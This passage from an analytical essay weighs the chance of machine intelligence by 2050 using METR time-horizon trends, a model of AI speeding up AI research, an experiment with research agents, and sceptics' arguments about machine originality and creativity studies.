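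| 2 years | 12 | 33 years | 6 years | Almost 4 months |
| 3 years | 8 | 2 years | Almost 5 months | 1 week |
| 4 years | 6 | 6 months | 5 weeks | 1 day |

If the horizon doubles every two years, it will grow from 16 hours to about 65,000 hours by 2050, or 33 working years, which is most of a career. That rate is pessimistic, because even if effective compute grew only 1.8-fold a year, as Cotra originally assumed, the conversions above imply a doubling about every 16 months. To stay below one working year until 2050, the horizon would have to double less than once every three and a half years, about a sixth of the average rate since 2019.

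So an even chance by 2050 doesn't depend on the fast trend, but it does assume that the skill METR measures is the one machine intelligence requires, or at least that improving it also leads to that skill.

### Whether METR measures the right skill

A model that fails half the time is not a substitute for a skilled worker. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons are four to six times shorter at 80% success than at 50%. If they are five times shorter, β in the formula is about 0.86, and a model with a 16-hour horizon at 50% success has a horizon of about 3 hours at 80%, half an hour at 95% and less than five minutes at 99%. The last two figures are extrapolated from the curve, since METR has too few tasks to measure such high success rates.

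But the 80% horizon has doubled about as fast as the 50% one, so requiring more reliability delays the date by a fixed number of doublings. Going from 50% to 80% adds a little over two doublings, which is less than five years even at one doubling every two years. Requiring 99% adds almost eight, or about fifteen years at that rate. A 99% standard would be harsh, because the skilled people METR timed on the longer tasks succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts.

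The difference between tidy tasks and real work is more serious. A program scores all of METR's tasks, whereas a real project often has no clear test of success, and the worker has to find out what matters and deal with other people. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness" and found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but that performance was improving about as fast on the messier half as on the less messy half. This gives the extrapolation some support, though even the messier tasks had to be suitable for automatic scoring.

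METR's time estimates also fit a newcomer better than an experienced employee. METR tested models on real changes to its own software, which took outside contractors 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The models' success rates matched those predicted from the contractors' times and were lower than those predicted from the maintainers' times. Much of what a skilled person knows is specific to their own project, and a time horizon measured in contractor hours doesn't account for that knowledge.

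Naam thinks the gap is larger still. He compared the benchmark projections with data that OpenAI and Google published in 2026 about how their own staff use AI. He estimates that AI can complete real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80% success. The OpenAI figure includes his adjustment for unclear or impossible requests and for faulty tools. A projection from the ECI gives lengths 33 times greater than OpenAI's and 41 times greater than Google's. Experts might be up to ten times faster than the people METR timed, which would explain much but not all of the gap.

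A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. At recent benchmark rates that would be a delay of around two years, and at one doubling every two years it would be ten. Because the delay depends on the growth rate, Naam's other finding matters more. He reports that the horizon on real work at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend would imply. Starting from 9 minutes, the horizon would have to double at least once every 21 months to reach one working year by 2050. If it doubles every three years, it will reach only about one working week by then.

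Four months of data from one company can't establish a trend for the next 24 years. The figures could also understate progress if staff gave the models harder tasks as the models improved, because the success rate for tasks of a given length would rise less than ability did. But they record the work that the extrapolation is supposed to be about, so anyone who relies on benchmarks should want to see these figures improve.

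High benchmark scores don't settle the matter either. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. But developers can train models on tasks like those in a benchmark, so a saturated benchmark is much weaker evidence about skills that nobody knows how to grade. The organisers of ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, similarly warn in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* that saturating their benchmark would not prove that a model is AGI.

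The economic evidence is weak on both sides. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firm over the past three years. The executives expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three. But in 2023 the best model could do half of the tasks that take a person about four minutes, so firms had little to adopt for much of that period. Slow adoption is a less convincing explanation for Naam's figures, because AI companies have a strong incentive to use their own systems.

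Suppose a forecaster gives machine intelligence a 90% chance by 2050 if the measured skill carries over to open-ended work. If it doesn't, they fall back on the field's record of failure, which gives at most 25% by Laplace's rule. To reach an even chance overall, they need to be only about 38% confident that the skill carries over, or 49% if they fall back on 11% instead. So they can reach an even chance while thinking the extrapolation is probably wrong, but if they give it only one chance in five, their forecast should be well below one half.

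### The condition for a self-sustaining loop

Steady extrapolation would underestimate progress if AI speeds up AI research. Better AI would speed up the research that produces still better AI, so progress could accelerate without any more people or chips. In 1965 I. J. Good wrote that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. The explosion might not follow, because research usually gets harder as people use up the easier ideas.

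Suppose that AI does all the research, and that doubling the efficiency of its algorithms lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. If each doubling takes one and a half times as much work as the one before, twice as many researchers will finish it in three quarters of the time. If the first doubling takes a year, the second will take nine months and the third about seven. Any number of doublings would take less than four years in total, although a physical limit would stop them at some point. If each doubling instead takes three times as much work as the one before, twice as many researchers will need one and a half times as long, and progress will slow down.

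The feedback loop in which AI advances AI research sustains itself if each doubling of research input at least doubles capability.

In practice, AI does only part of the research, and capability is not the same as efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues therefore multiply three quantities, and the loop accelerates by itself only if the product is greater than one:

- how much algorithmic efficiency improves when research effort increases;
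- how much effective research effort increases when AI becomes more capable;
- how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve.

They put the first factor at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. For the last factor, they use 6.5 ECI points for each 2.7-fold improvement in algorithms, which is the same as 4.5 points per doubling. The product is therefore greater than one only if each extra ECI point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

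The best available estimate is that engineers' productivity rises by about 9% per point. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out alongside Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, studies had not clearly shown any gain in engineers' productivity. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude multiplied their productivity by four. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8 are 16 points apart, and 9% compounded over 16 points gives roughly that fourfold gain. The product is then about 0.56, so the loop is a little over half as strong as it would need to be.

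A loop of that strength would still more than double the effect of adding people and chips. If they improve algorithms by 1%, the better AI brings another 0.56%, that brings about 0.3%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. But progress would slow when people stopped adding more. The loop would therefore only partly offset the limits on chips and electricity in the 2030s, and some of its effect is probably already in the recent trend.

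These numbers are uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and technical workers whom METR surveyed reported a gain of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain would halve the product, to 0.28. However, one estimate puts algorithmic improvement at tenfold a year instead of threefold. With research inputs still tripling, the threshold would then fall to about 7%, and the 9% figure would exceed it. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the latest models probably add more per point than the earlier ones did. I think the calculation is a reason to doubt that a self-sustaining loop has begun, but very little evidence about the 2030s.

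### Where the loop could stall

Even a loop that passed the threshold could fail later. By one estimate, 90% of OpenAI's research computation in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If that computation stops growing, a company with ten times as many AI researchers may find only that they wait longer for chips.

AI may also speed up only part of the work. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI made that process free, the total cost would fall by only half. Some improvements are also limited in size. Code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. In cases like these, Cunningham and colleagues expect a "growth spurt" that fades once the slow part limits overall progress.

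Their worry about narrow progress is the most directly relevant to whether machine intelligence will arrive by 2050. AI could become very good at making algorithms more efficient, a task with quick and clear feedback, without improving much at work that is hard to judge. The loop would then keep speeding up without producing the missing ability. But a narrow system might also happen to produce a general improvement, such as a way to learn from far fewer examples.

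*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents another model that accounts for the delay between improving a system and getting useful research from it. This delay matters little for a forecast with 24 years to run, because even if each cycle of improvement and research took a year, there would be time for more than twenty by 2050.

### What the laboratories report

AI companies have published their own measurements. Cunningham and colleagues relay that the lines of code each Anthropic engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, since a model can easily write more than a task needs. Anthropic also compared its models with human researchers at choosing the next step in a research project. Claude models from 2025 did better than people half of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better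 64% of the time. This comparison is more relevant because it concerns research taste, the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing, although choosing the next step is easier than choosing the project.

OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation going to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. It also said that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks, but *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that the smaller model's 81-page safety report doesn't mention this. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, is the first that OpenAI has released after judging that it meets the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. These claims come from companies that gain from impressive results, although a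 company also has reasons not to announce that its product is dangerous.

METR has examined some of Anthropic's internal data. By Naam's account, it estimated that Anthropic's own capability index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, and judged that AI-assisted research probably accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026. Naam complains that Anthropic made METR remove the most compelling evidence from its report. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Without the data, outsiders can't determine how much of it came from AI-assisted research.

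### Agents on open research questions

Most tests of AI as a researcher ask it to improve a numerical score. Kirgis and colleagues tested whether AI could answer research questions that had no such score. They used the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model learned from. The AI could not look up the findings, and the papers' authors, who had spent months on the same questions, could judge its answers.

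For each question, the researchers gave an agent (a model that can use tools and act by itself for long periods) six days, \$3,000 to run the model and access to extra chips for experiments. The agents, which used Claude Opus 4.8, read the literature, repaired faulty machines and ran hundreds of experiments without help on the research. Nine of the eleven collaborators who had made predictions on this point had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

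The original authors gave the agents' two papers scores of 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. The agents had started with sensible hypotheses, similar to the authors' own early ideas, but dropped them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried six approaches, gave up on all of them within fourteen hours and then argued that no solution of that kind existed, which one reviewer called a "proof by example".

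The agents also had AI reviewers, which raised many of the same criticisms as the human experts. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither agent started over, though both finished with more than half their money unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, it found better data but made most of the same mistakes, and it used up its \$3,000 in a little over two days.

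Two papers are a tiny sample. The graders were co-authors of the evaluation, knew that AI had written the papers, and had their own approaches to the same questions. Members of the core team disclose that they already doubted that runaway self-improvement was near. The agents had six days, much less time than the original authors spent, although they hardly behaved as if they were short of time. I don't think any of this redeems the two papers, but it limits what we can infer from them about other questions and newer models.

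A lack of originality alone does not easily explain the result. The persona paper's best score was for originality, at 3 out of 4, and the agents' first ideas were reasonable. They failed later, when they had to notice that a test was too weak or find another way to approach the question. The collaborators disagree about whether to call this a lack of creativity, poor judgement or a habit of getting stuck on an early conclusion.

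It is also unclear how much this weakness would hold back the loop. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge they don't know how much progress in AI depends on open-ended research and how much comes from improving results on known measures, which agents already do well. If AI reviewers can reliably recognise good research, developers could train agents to produce it by using the reviewers' verdicts as a reward. The reviewers consistently rejected both papers, but both deserved rejection, so the experiment can't show whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one.

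## The argument that machines lack curiosity and originality

The agents that wrote the two rejected papers started with reasonable ideas and then judged badly what to do with them. Many sceptics think machines fail at open-ended work because they lack something that more practice will not supply. Their argument has three premises:

- Machine intelligence requires originality and creative curiosity.
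- Present methods cannot give machines these qualities.
- Nobody will find a method that can by the end of 2050.

The conclusion that machine intelligence will not arrive by 2050 follows only if all three premises are true, and any of them could be false. Machines might do nearly all intellectual work without much originality, present methods might supply it, or somebody might invent a better method in the 2030s.

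Most people will be unsure of each premise to some degree. Suppose someone is 90% sure that originality is necessary, 80% sure that present methods can't supply it if it is, and 60% sure that nobody will find another way if they can't. The chance that the whole argument is sound is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6, or 43%. If this person would otherwise give machine intelligence a 75% chance of arriving by 2050, multiplying that by the 57% chance that the argument is unsound also gives about 43%. The argument can easily bring a forecast somewhat below one half in this way, but to get below 5% from the same starting point, this person would have to be about 98% sure of each of the three premises, all of which are disputed.

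### How much originality the work requires

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, complained in his essay *The Einstein AI Model* (2025) that language models are good at answering questions but bad at thinking of ones nobody has asked. He had the same weakness himself, and found during his doctorate that it made him a mediocre researcher, though he had been a top student. In his view, language models fill gaps in what people already know, whereas Copernicus proposed, against everything he had learned, that the Earth goes round the Sun. Most benchmarks can't reveal this weakness, since they consist of questions with known answers.

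Wolf is probably right about what great science takes, but by his own account a person can earn a doctorate without it. Machine intelligence only has to match skilled people. Auditing accounts, translating a contract or diagnosing a patient takes good judgement about unfamiliar cases, but rarely an idea no one has had before. An ordinary astronomer has to find questions worth a year's work, which is much less than Copernicus did. The premise still holds in this modest form, because "nearly all" intellectual work includes research, design and fiction.

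Curiosity is less clearly necessary than originality. Natural selection produced eyes and wings without any curiosity. People could also choose the questions for machines to answer. That would leave some skilled work to people, since running a research group consists largely of choosing questions. On a generous reading, this work could count among the exceptions that "nearly all" allows.

### Lovelace's objection

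The doubt that machines can originate anything is older than electronic computers. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

Alan Turing answered Lovelace's objection in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He noted that she had described the machine she knew, which did not show that no machine could ever think for itself. He also asked how anyone can be sure that their own original work did not grow from a seed planted by a teacher. He added that machines often surprised him because he had not worked out everything that followed from his instructions. He expected critics to say that the surprise was a creative act of his own and no credit to the machine, and he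 replied that being surprised by another person's remark requires the same creative act.

Surprise is a low standard, since a faulty calculator can surprise its owner. Turing gave a better answer later in the same paper, where he proposed building a machine that learns. He thought its teacher would often know very little about what was going on inside it. Language models fit that description. No programmer knows how to write rules for summarising a novel, yet models learned to do it from examples. Lovelace's reason therefore no longer applies, and modern sceptics usually argue instead that a model can only rearrange what people have already written.

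### Recombination and judgement

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, in *The Creative Mind* (1990), distinguished three kinds of creativity, which help to show what "only rearranging" would rule out:

- Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when physicists compared the atom to a solar system.
- Exploratory creativity finds new things within accepted rules, as when a composer writes another fugue in an established style.
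- Transformational creativity changes the rules, so that people can have ideas that were impossible before. In 1865 August Kekulé proposed that the carbon atoms in benzene form a ring, when chemists had been thinking in terms of open chains.

A sceptic can accept that machines combine and explore ideas but deny that they can transform them. But much of people's originality comes from combining ideas. Charles Darwin arrived at natural selection by combining what he knew about breeding pigeons with Thomas Malthus's argument that populations outgrow their food supply.

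New combinations of existing concepts also don't run out quickly. Ten thousand concepts form about 50 million pairs. Someone who judged one pair a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than 400 years to judge them all, and judging every group of three at the same rate would take about 1.4 million years. Nearly all of these combinations would be worthless. A machine that could only recombine existing concepts would therefore have plenty of new ideas, but it would need some way to recognise the few good ones.

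Transformation has the same difficulty. A simple program can deny one of the axioms of geometry at random. The mathematicians who developed non-Euclidean geometry denied Euclid's assumption about parallel lines, but they also had to see that the result was worth years of study. In a 1998 paper on creativity and AI, Boden expected computers to have more trouble judging new ideas than producing them. The agents' papers are a small piece of evidence that she was right.

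### Whether human writing sets a ceiling

A system trained to imitate people may still do better than they do, partly because its training text comes from a great many people, each of whom knows very little of the whole. A model that has learned from all of them may connect results from two fields whose specialists never read each other's work. People also make different mistakes, and some of these cancel out when a model learns from many people. Edwin Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a model on chess games between players rated 1000 or below, and it played at a rating of about 1500. This is an improvement in skill, but it is little evidence that a model can produce new ideas.

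Reinforcement learning can work without human examples. AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules of Go, played against itself and became stronger than any human player. But the rules of Go determine who has won, and nobody has an equally reliable test of whether a question was worth asking. The lack of such a test is a better objection than the one about imitation.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, criticizes reinforcement learning even for tasks whose answers can be checked. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he pointed out that a model usually gets one reward for a whole attempt, so if the final answer is right, training encourages every step that led to it, including the wrong turns. He also complained that models' answers are repetitive, and that ChatGPT has only about three jokes. This repetition could come from how companies finish training their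 models, since training by reward tends to narrow a model's range of answers, and it need not be a limit of neural networks in general.

Other researchers eventually show whether a question was good by building on the answer or ignoring it. But if machines can learonly from this slow feedback, training them would take the amount of compute in Cotra's long-horizon estimate. Of the three growth paths derived from her anchors, only the fastest reaches that amount by 2050. Rewarding models for questions that expert reviewers like would take less compute, but the models might learn to favour questions that are already fashionable.

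### Skill and the ability to learn

François Chollet, the AI researcher who co-founded the ARC Prize for progress on novel puzzles, thinks most tests measure skill rather than intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that developers can reach almost any level of skill at a fixed task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system uses what it already knows, plus new experience, to gain skill at unfamiliar tasks. If two people play Go equally well, but one has played a thousand games and the other five million, the first is more intelligent in Chollet's sense. Language models do poorly by this measure because they need more text than a person could read in many lifetimes.

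The definition matters for originality because there is little data about anything new. But the forecast for 2050 is about what machines will be able to do, however inefficiently they learn to do it. A machine that read a million times as much law as any lawyer would still count if it became as good as a lawyer. Inefficient learning is a serious obstacle only in work, such as research, that keeps producing situations unlike anything in the training data. The best systems now do far better than those of 2019 on the kind of puzzle that Chollet designed to measure how efficiently a system learns.

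Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, makes a similar distinction in an extract from his book *2062* (2018) published by Scroll.in. He says people confuse doing a task with getting better at learning it. Deep Speech 2, a program made by the Chinese company Baidu, learned to transcribe Mandarin better than people can. If it had to start again, it would take just as long, whereas people become better learners as they learn more. Walsh also counts creativity as one of the abilities that make up intelligence. He argues that a dog with a faster brain would still dream of chasing squirrels, so he doubts that faster computers will help much.

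His example is out of date, because in 2020 the developers of GPT-3 found that larger language models were better at picking up a new task from a few examples in the prompt. General training therefore does make a system a quicker learner in at least one sense, although the model's parameters stay the same and it loses the new skill when the examples are gone. The dog is also a poor comparison for training with more compute, which produces a different network with more knowledge. It fits better when a company runs the same model faster or in more copies. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that extra copies would not make any individual model more intelligent, although a large organisation of them might be more capable as a group. It leaves open whether enough gains in quantity would produce a large improvement in quality.

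Walsh expected computers to take at least another 50 years to match people (2068 or later), and possibly more than a century. He argued that several breakthroughs are still missing and that it is very hard to predict when they will happen. That uncertainty means they could also happen early.

### Deutsch on explanation

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of the theory of quantum computing, is certain that AGI is possible, because a universal computer can simulate any physical process, including those in the brain. In *Creative Blocks* (2012), he nevertheless argued that the field had made no progress towards it. He thinks that people can create new explanations and programs can't. He follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientists guess at theories and then criticise their guesses, rather than extracting theories from observations. Someone could watch a million sunrises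 and expect another tomorrow without guessing that the Earth turns. Nobody knows how minds come up with good guesses, so Deutsch thinks that AGI requires a breakthrough in philosophy and that faster computers won't bring it about.

But people have often built things before they could explain them. Steam engines ran for more than a century before anyone had a proper theory of heat. Natural selection produced creatures that can explain things, though no theory of explanation guided the process. Language models write correct Python, although nobody programs the rules of its grammar into them. Deutsch could reply that those rules were implicit in their training examples, and that a new explanation is not implicit in anything. The distinction is fair, and the way to test it is to look at what machines have discovered.

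Even if Deutsch is right about explanation, he gives little support to a late date for machine intelligence. He also holds that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge, since anyone who could predict an idea in detail would already have it. He allows that only one idea may be missing, though he thinks it would have to be one of the best anyone has ever had.

### When the critics expect something better

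Several of the best-known critics of present methods expect machine intelligence well before 2050.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks language models will never reach human-level intelligence. Part of his case is that young children take in a huge amount of visual data. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain about two megabytes a second, the child has received roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, about as much data as all the text used to train the largest models. LeCun concludes that text provides too little information for learning how the world works. In a report on the future of research, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scholarly society, argues that text leaves out the everyday knowledge its writers take for granted, and that a system can't learn how to act by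 watching passively (AAAI 2025). But people who are blind from birth become good lawyers and mathematicians, so the number of bytes can't be what matters most. AAAI (2025) also sees no intrinsic obstacle to building robots with human-level intelligence.

LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that builds "world models", which learn to predict what will happen in a situation instead of what word comes next. In 2024 he said that getting this approach to work would take years, if not a decade. He agrees that present methods are inadequate but doesn't accept that nobody will replace them in time.

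Karpathy told Patel that AGI was about a decade away, mainly because models are unreliable and can't keep learning on the job. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports his observation that the best models solve complex mathematics problems but still fail at some "very dumb problems". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, sets a higher standard for AGI than most forecasters, since his definition includes the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists. According to Fortune (2026), he thinks AGI may need one or two more breakthroughs, and he considers inventing an important conjecture much harder than proving one. He still gave AGI about an even chance of arriving by the end of the decade.

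Chollet thinks the popularity of language models has slowed the field down. Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, reports that he said in 2024 that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years. A delay of that length matters much less to a forecast for 2050 than to one for 2030. But in 2025 Chollet said he had shortened his own estimate of the time to AGI from about ten years to about five.

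These dates deserve somewhat less weight because LeCun and Chollet are both building alternatives to language models, which gives them a motive to believe they will succeed soon, and Hassabis runs one of the leading laboratories. But a sceptic who relies on their criticism of language models needs a further reason to reject their view of what comes next.

If machines lack an ability today, that is not much reason to think they will still lack it in 2050, because 24 years is a long time in this field. In 2007 researchers at Microsoft designed a security check that asked users to pick out the cats from photographs of cats and dogs, because programs were so bad at it. By 2014 a neural network could tell them apart almost 99% of the time. But this success was picked with hindsight. No robot could tidy an unfamiliar house in 2002, and robots still can't do it reliably. It is more useful to ask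 whether people are making progress on the missing ability and have strong reasons to continue. Both are clearly true of learning from experience and judging research.

### Polls on whether present methods suffice

Sarma and colleagues list three disagreements that make forecasts differ: whether current approaches are adequate, how quickly AI will spread, and how suddenly it will improve. In the most quoted poll on the first of these, part of the AAAI report, 76% of those who answered said "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

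Press coverage has often narrowed this result. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reports that 76% of 475 researchers doubted that scaling large language models would lead to AGI, but the question covered all current approaches. The 76% may also not refer to all 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. Only 31% chose robots and other embodied systems, for example. People who cared enough about AGI to choose that topic may have had unusual views on it. The Decoder reports that the sample was 67% academic and more than half North American. The survey also took place before most of the progress of 2025 and 2026.

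"Scaling up" suggests doing the same thing with more data and computing power, so someone who expects present methods to succeed after a few improvements could have answered "unlikely". The question also had no deadline and did not ask about new methods, so researchers who expect somebody to invent what is missing could give the same answer and still expect high-level machine intelligence in the 2040s, as the AI Impacts surveys suggest.

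The Cybernews poll of October 2026 asked more directly whether present methods are enough. According to Playtech, 52.4% thought AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% said current methods were sufficient, and 26.2% said they might be. This is close to an even split for such a small sample. Comparing it with the 76% doesn't show that researchers have changed their minds, because the questions and samples were different.

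### Forecasts close to zero

Bui (2025), in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, argues that AGI cannot emerge from current kinds of neural network at any scale. Even if that is correct, it establishes only one of the three premises.

In 2022 the Future Fund, a charitable foundation, offered prizes for essays that could change its forecasts for AGI, which were 20% by 2043 and 60% by 2100. Some entrants argued that the chance was 1% or less. One argument was that nobody understands working memory, few discoveries about neural networks have lasted, and researchers have no usable definition of general intelligence. Much of this is reasonable as a list of problems. Memory remains a weakness, and Hassabis still includes it among the gaps. But the 1% figure comes simply from describing the chance of solving these problems as slim and taking slim to mean 1%. A forecast needs an estimate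 of how quickly such problems get solved, and the argument doesn't include one.

Another argument was that neural networks only mimic systems of exact rules. For example, a model trained on old Python code would not know about a kind of statement added to the language later, while a programmer could look up the rule and use it at once. This was a sensible criticism in 2022, but today's models can read the documentation too.

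The most careful case for a tiny probability is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), by Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders. They asked whether machines would be able to do nearly all human work, including physical work, for less than \$25 an hour. They listed ten things that would all have to happen and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

| Step | Probability |
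|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% |
| The machines learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running them costs less than \$25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist | 60% |
| Chip and power production grows enough | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't prevent it | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| Wars don't prevent it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't prevent it | 90% |
| Economic depressions don't prevent it | 95% |

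The product is 0.4%. Estimates built from long chains like this tend to be too low, because people find it hard to imagine a world where nine difficult steps have already succeeded, and in such a world the tenth would usually be easier too. The target is also much harder than machine intelligence, which does not require robots, low prices or mass production. Removing those three steps raises the product to about 9%. Machine intelligence doesn't require learning faster than a person either, and removing that step raises it to about 23%. That figure is for 2043, which leaves seven more years before the end of 2050. A lack of originality explains very little of why the 0.4% is so low, since Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought it more likely than not that someone would invent the necessary algorithms by 2043.

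## Experiments on the originality of machine ideas and writing

Some sceptics say that present methods cannot give machines originality. Researchers have partly tested this claim by giving people and language models the same creative tasks and comparing the results. Models usually do well when researchers score answers one at a time, but much worse when researchers look at many answers together or try the ideas out.

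### How researchers measure originality

Divergent-thinking tests measure how widely someone's answers range. In the Alternative Uses Task, people list unusual uses for a common object, such as a brick, and judges rate the answers. The Divergent Association Task needs no judges. People list ten words that are as different from one another as possible, and a program scores the list. The program represents each word as a series of numbers, called an embedding, based on which other words tend to occur near it. Words that people use in similar contexts get similar numbers. Zhuo, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity*, give the formula:

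score = 100 × (1 − average similarity of the 45 pairs of words).

The 26,585 people in the sample averaged 80.86, so the average similarity between two words on a list was about 0.19. A list can score well without being useful. The test may also suit language models unusually well, because the score depends on which words occur together, which models learn in training.

Blind ratings come closer to measuring what most people mean by originality. Experts read ideas or stories without knowing who wrote them, then score their novelty and usefulness. But they can judge novelty only against what they have read, and they often can't tell from a proposal whether the idea would work.

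Researchers can also measure the variety of a set of answers, by counting the distinct ideas or by comparing embeddings of the full texts. Variety matters because a clever idea is no longer new once a model has given it to another user. But variety has no value by itself, since a hundred random sentences would also be varied.

### People and models on divergent-thinking tests

Early results favoured the machines. In *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative*, Hubert, Awa and Zabelina (2024) compared GPT-4 with 151 people on three divergent-thinking tests, and GPT-4 gave more original answers on all three.

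Larger comparisons have given less clear results. *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse et al., 2026) compared 100,000 people with models released up to June 2025 on the ten-word test. Several models beat the average person, but the top half of the people averaged higher than any model.

That second result is less impressive than it sounds. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues chose the top half of people by their scores on the same test, so the group includes people who just had a lucky list, whereas each model's average includes its bad lists. If scores follow a bell curve with the average and spread that Zhuo and colleagues found, the top half of people would average about 86. GPT-4 averaged 85.6, better than 72% of the human scores, when Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues raised its temperature, which makes a model choose unlikely words more often.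 On this test, then, a good model scores like a somewhat above-average person. In longer work, such as film synopses, human writing still covered a wider range of ideas than GPT-4's by a similar measure.

Other studies disagree about whether models or people do better. A review by Huang, Liu and Yang (2026), *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners*, finds that models beat the average person in most comparisons, by 0.5 to 2.6 standard deviations, though the best people still beat the models. But Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, cite a study in which 9,198 people did slightly better than the models on the ten-word test. *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) attributes such contradictions largely to differences in method.

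Making models bigger doesn't help much. Zhuo and colleagues tested 35 models with between 14 million and 2.4 trillion parameters, asking each for 700 lists. Ten times as many parameters added about 1.5 points on average, less than a quarter of the standard deviation among people, and the gains shrank as the models grew. Film plots written by models showed similar diminishing returns.

### Research ideas before and after a trial

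*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) tested a task closer to science than listing unrelated words, with over 100 researchers in natural language processing. Forty-nine of them each wrote a research proposal on one of seven topics, and an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics. Another model rewrote all the proposals in one style so that the writing would not reveal who wrote them. Then 79 researchers reviewed them blind.

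The reviewers gave the machine's ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the experts' ideas 4.84, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The machine's ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility and slightly higher overall, but those differences could easily be due to chance.

The experts were probably not at their best. Thirty-seven of the 49 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of ideas they had worked on, which is close to typical. The agent generated 4,000 ideas on each topic and submitted only those it ranked highest. Reviewing was also very subjective. Si and colleagues split the reviewers into two groups, which agreed on which ideas belonged near the top or bottom 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

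In a follow-up, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, had 43 researchers carry out the ideas. Each received a random idea on a topic they knew, without being told whether a person or a machine had written it, and spent about 100 hours on it. They could change experimental details but not the main method. Other experts then reviewed the resulting papers blind. The table compares scores out of 10 for the same ideas before and after the researchers carried them out.

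| Quality | Experts' ideas, before | Experts' ideas, after | Machine's ideas, before | Machine's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

After the trial, scores for the machine's ideas fell far more than scores for the experts' ideas on every measure. Apart from the overall score, the largest drop was in effectiveness, which reviewers could only guess at before the trial. The machine's ideas finished behind the experts', but with only 43 projects, Si and colleagues could not rule out chance as the cause of the final gaps. The safest conclusion is that the machine's proposals had looked better than they were, though its ideas still ended up about as novel as the typical ideas of working researchers.

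### What newer models propose

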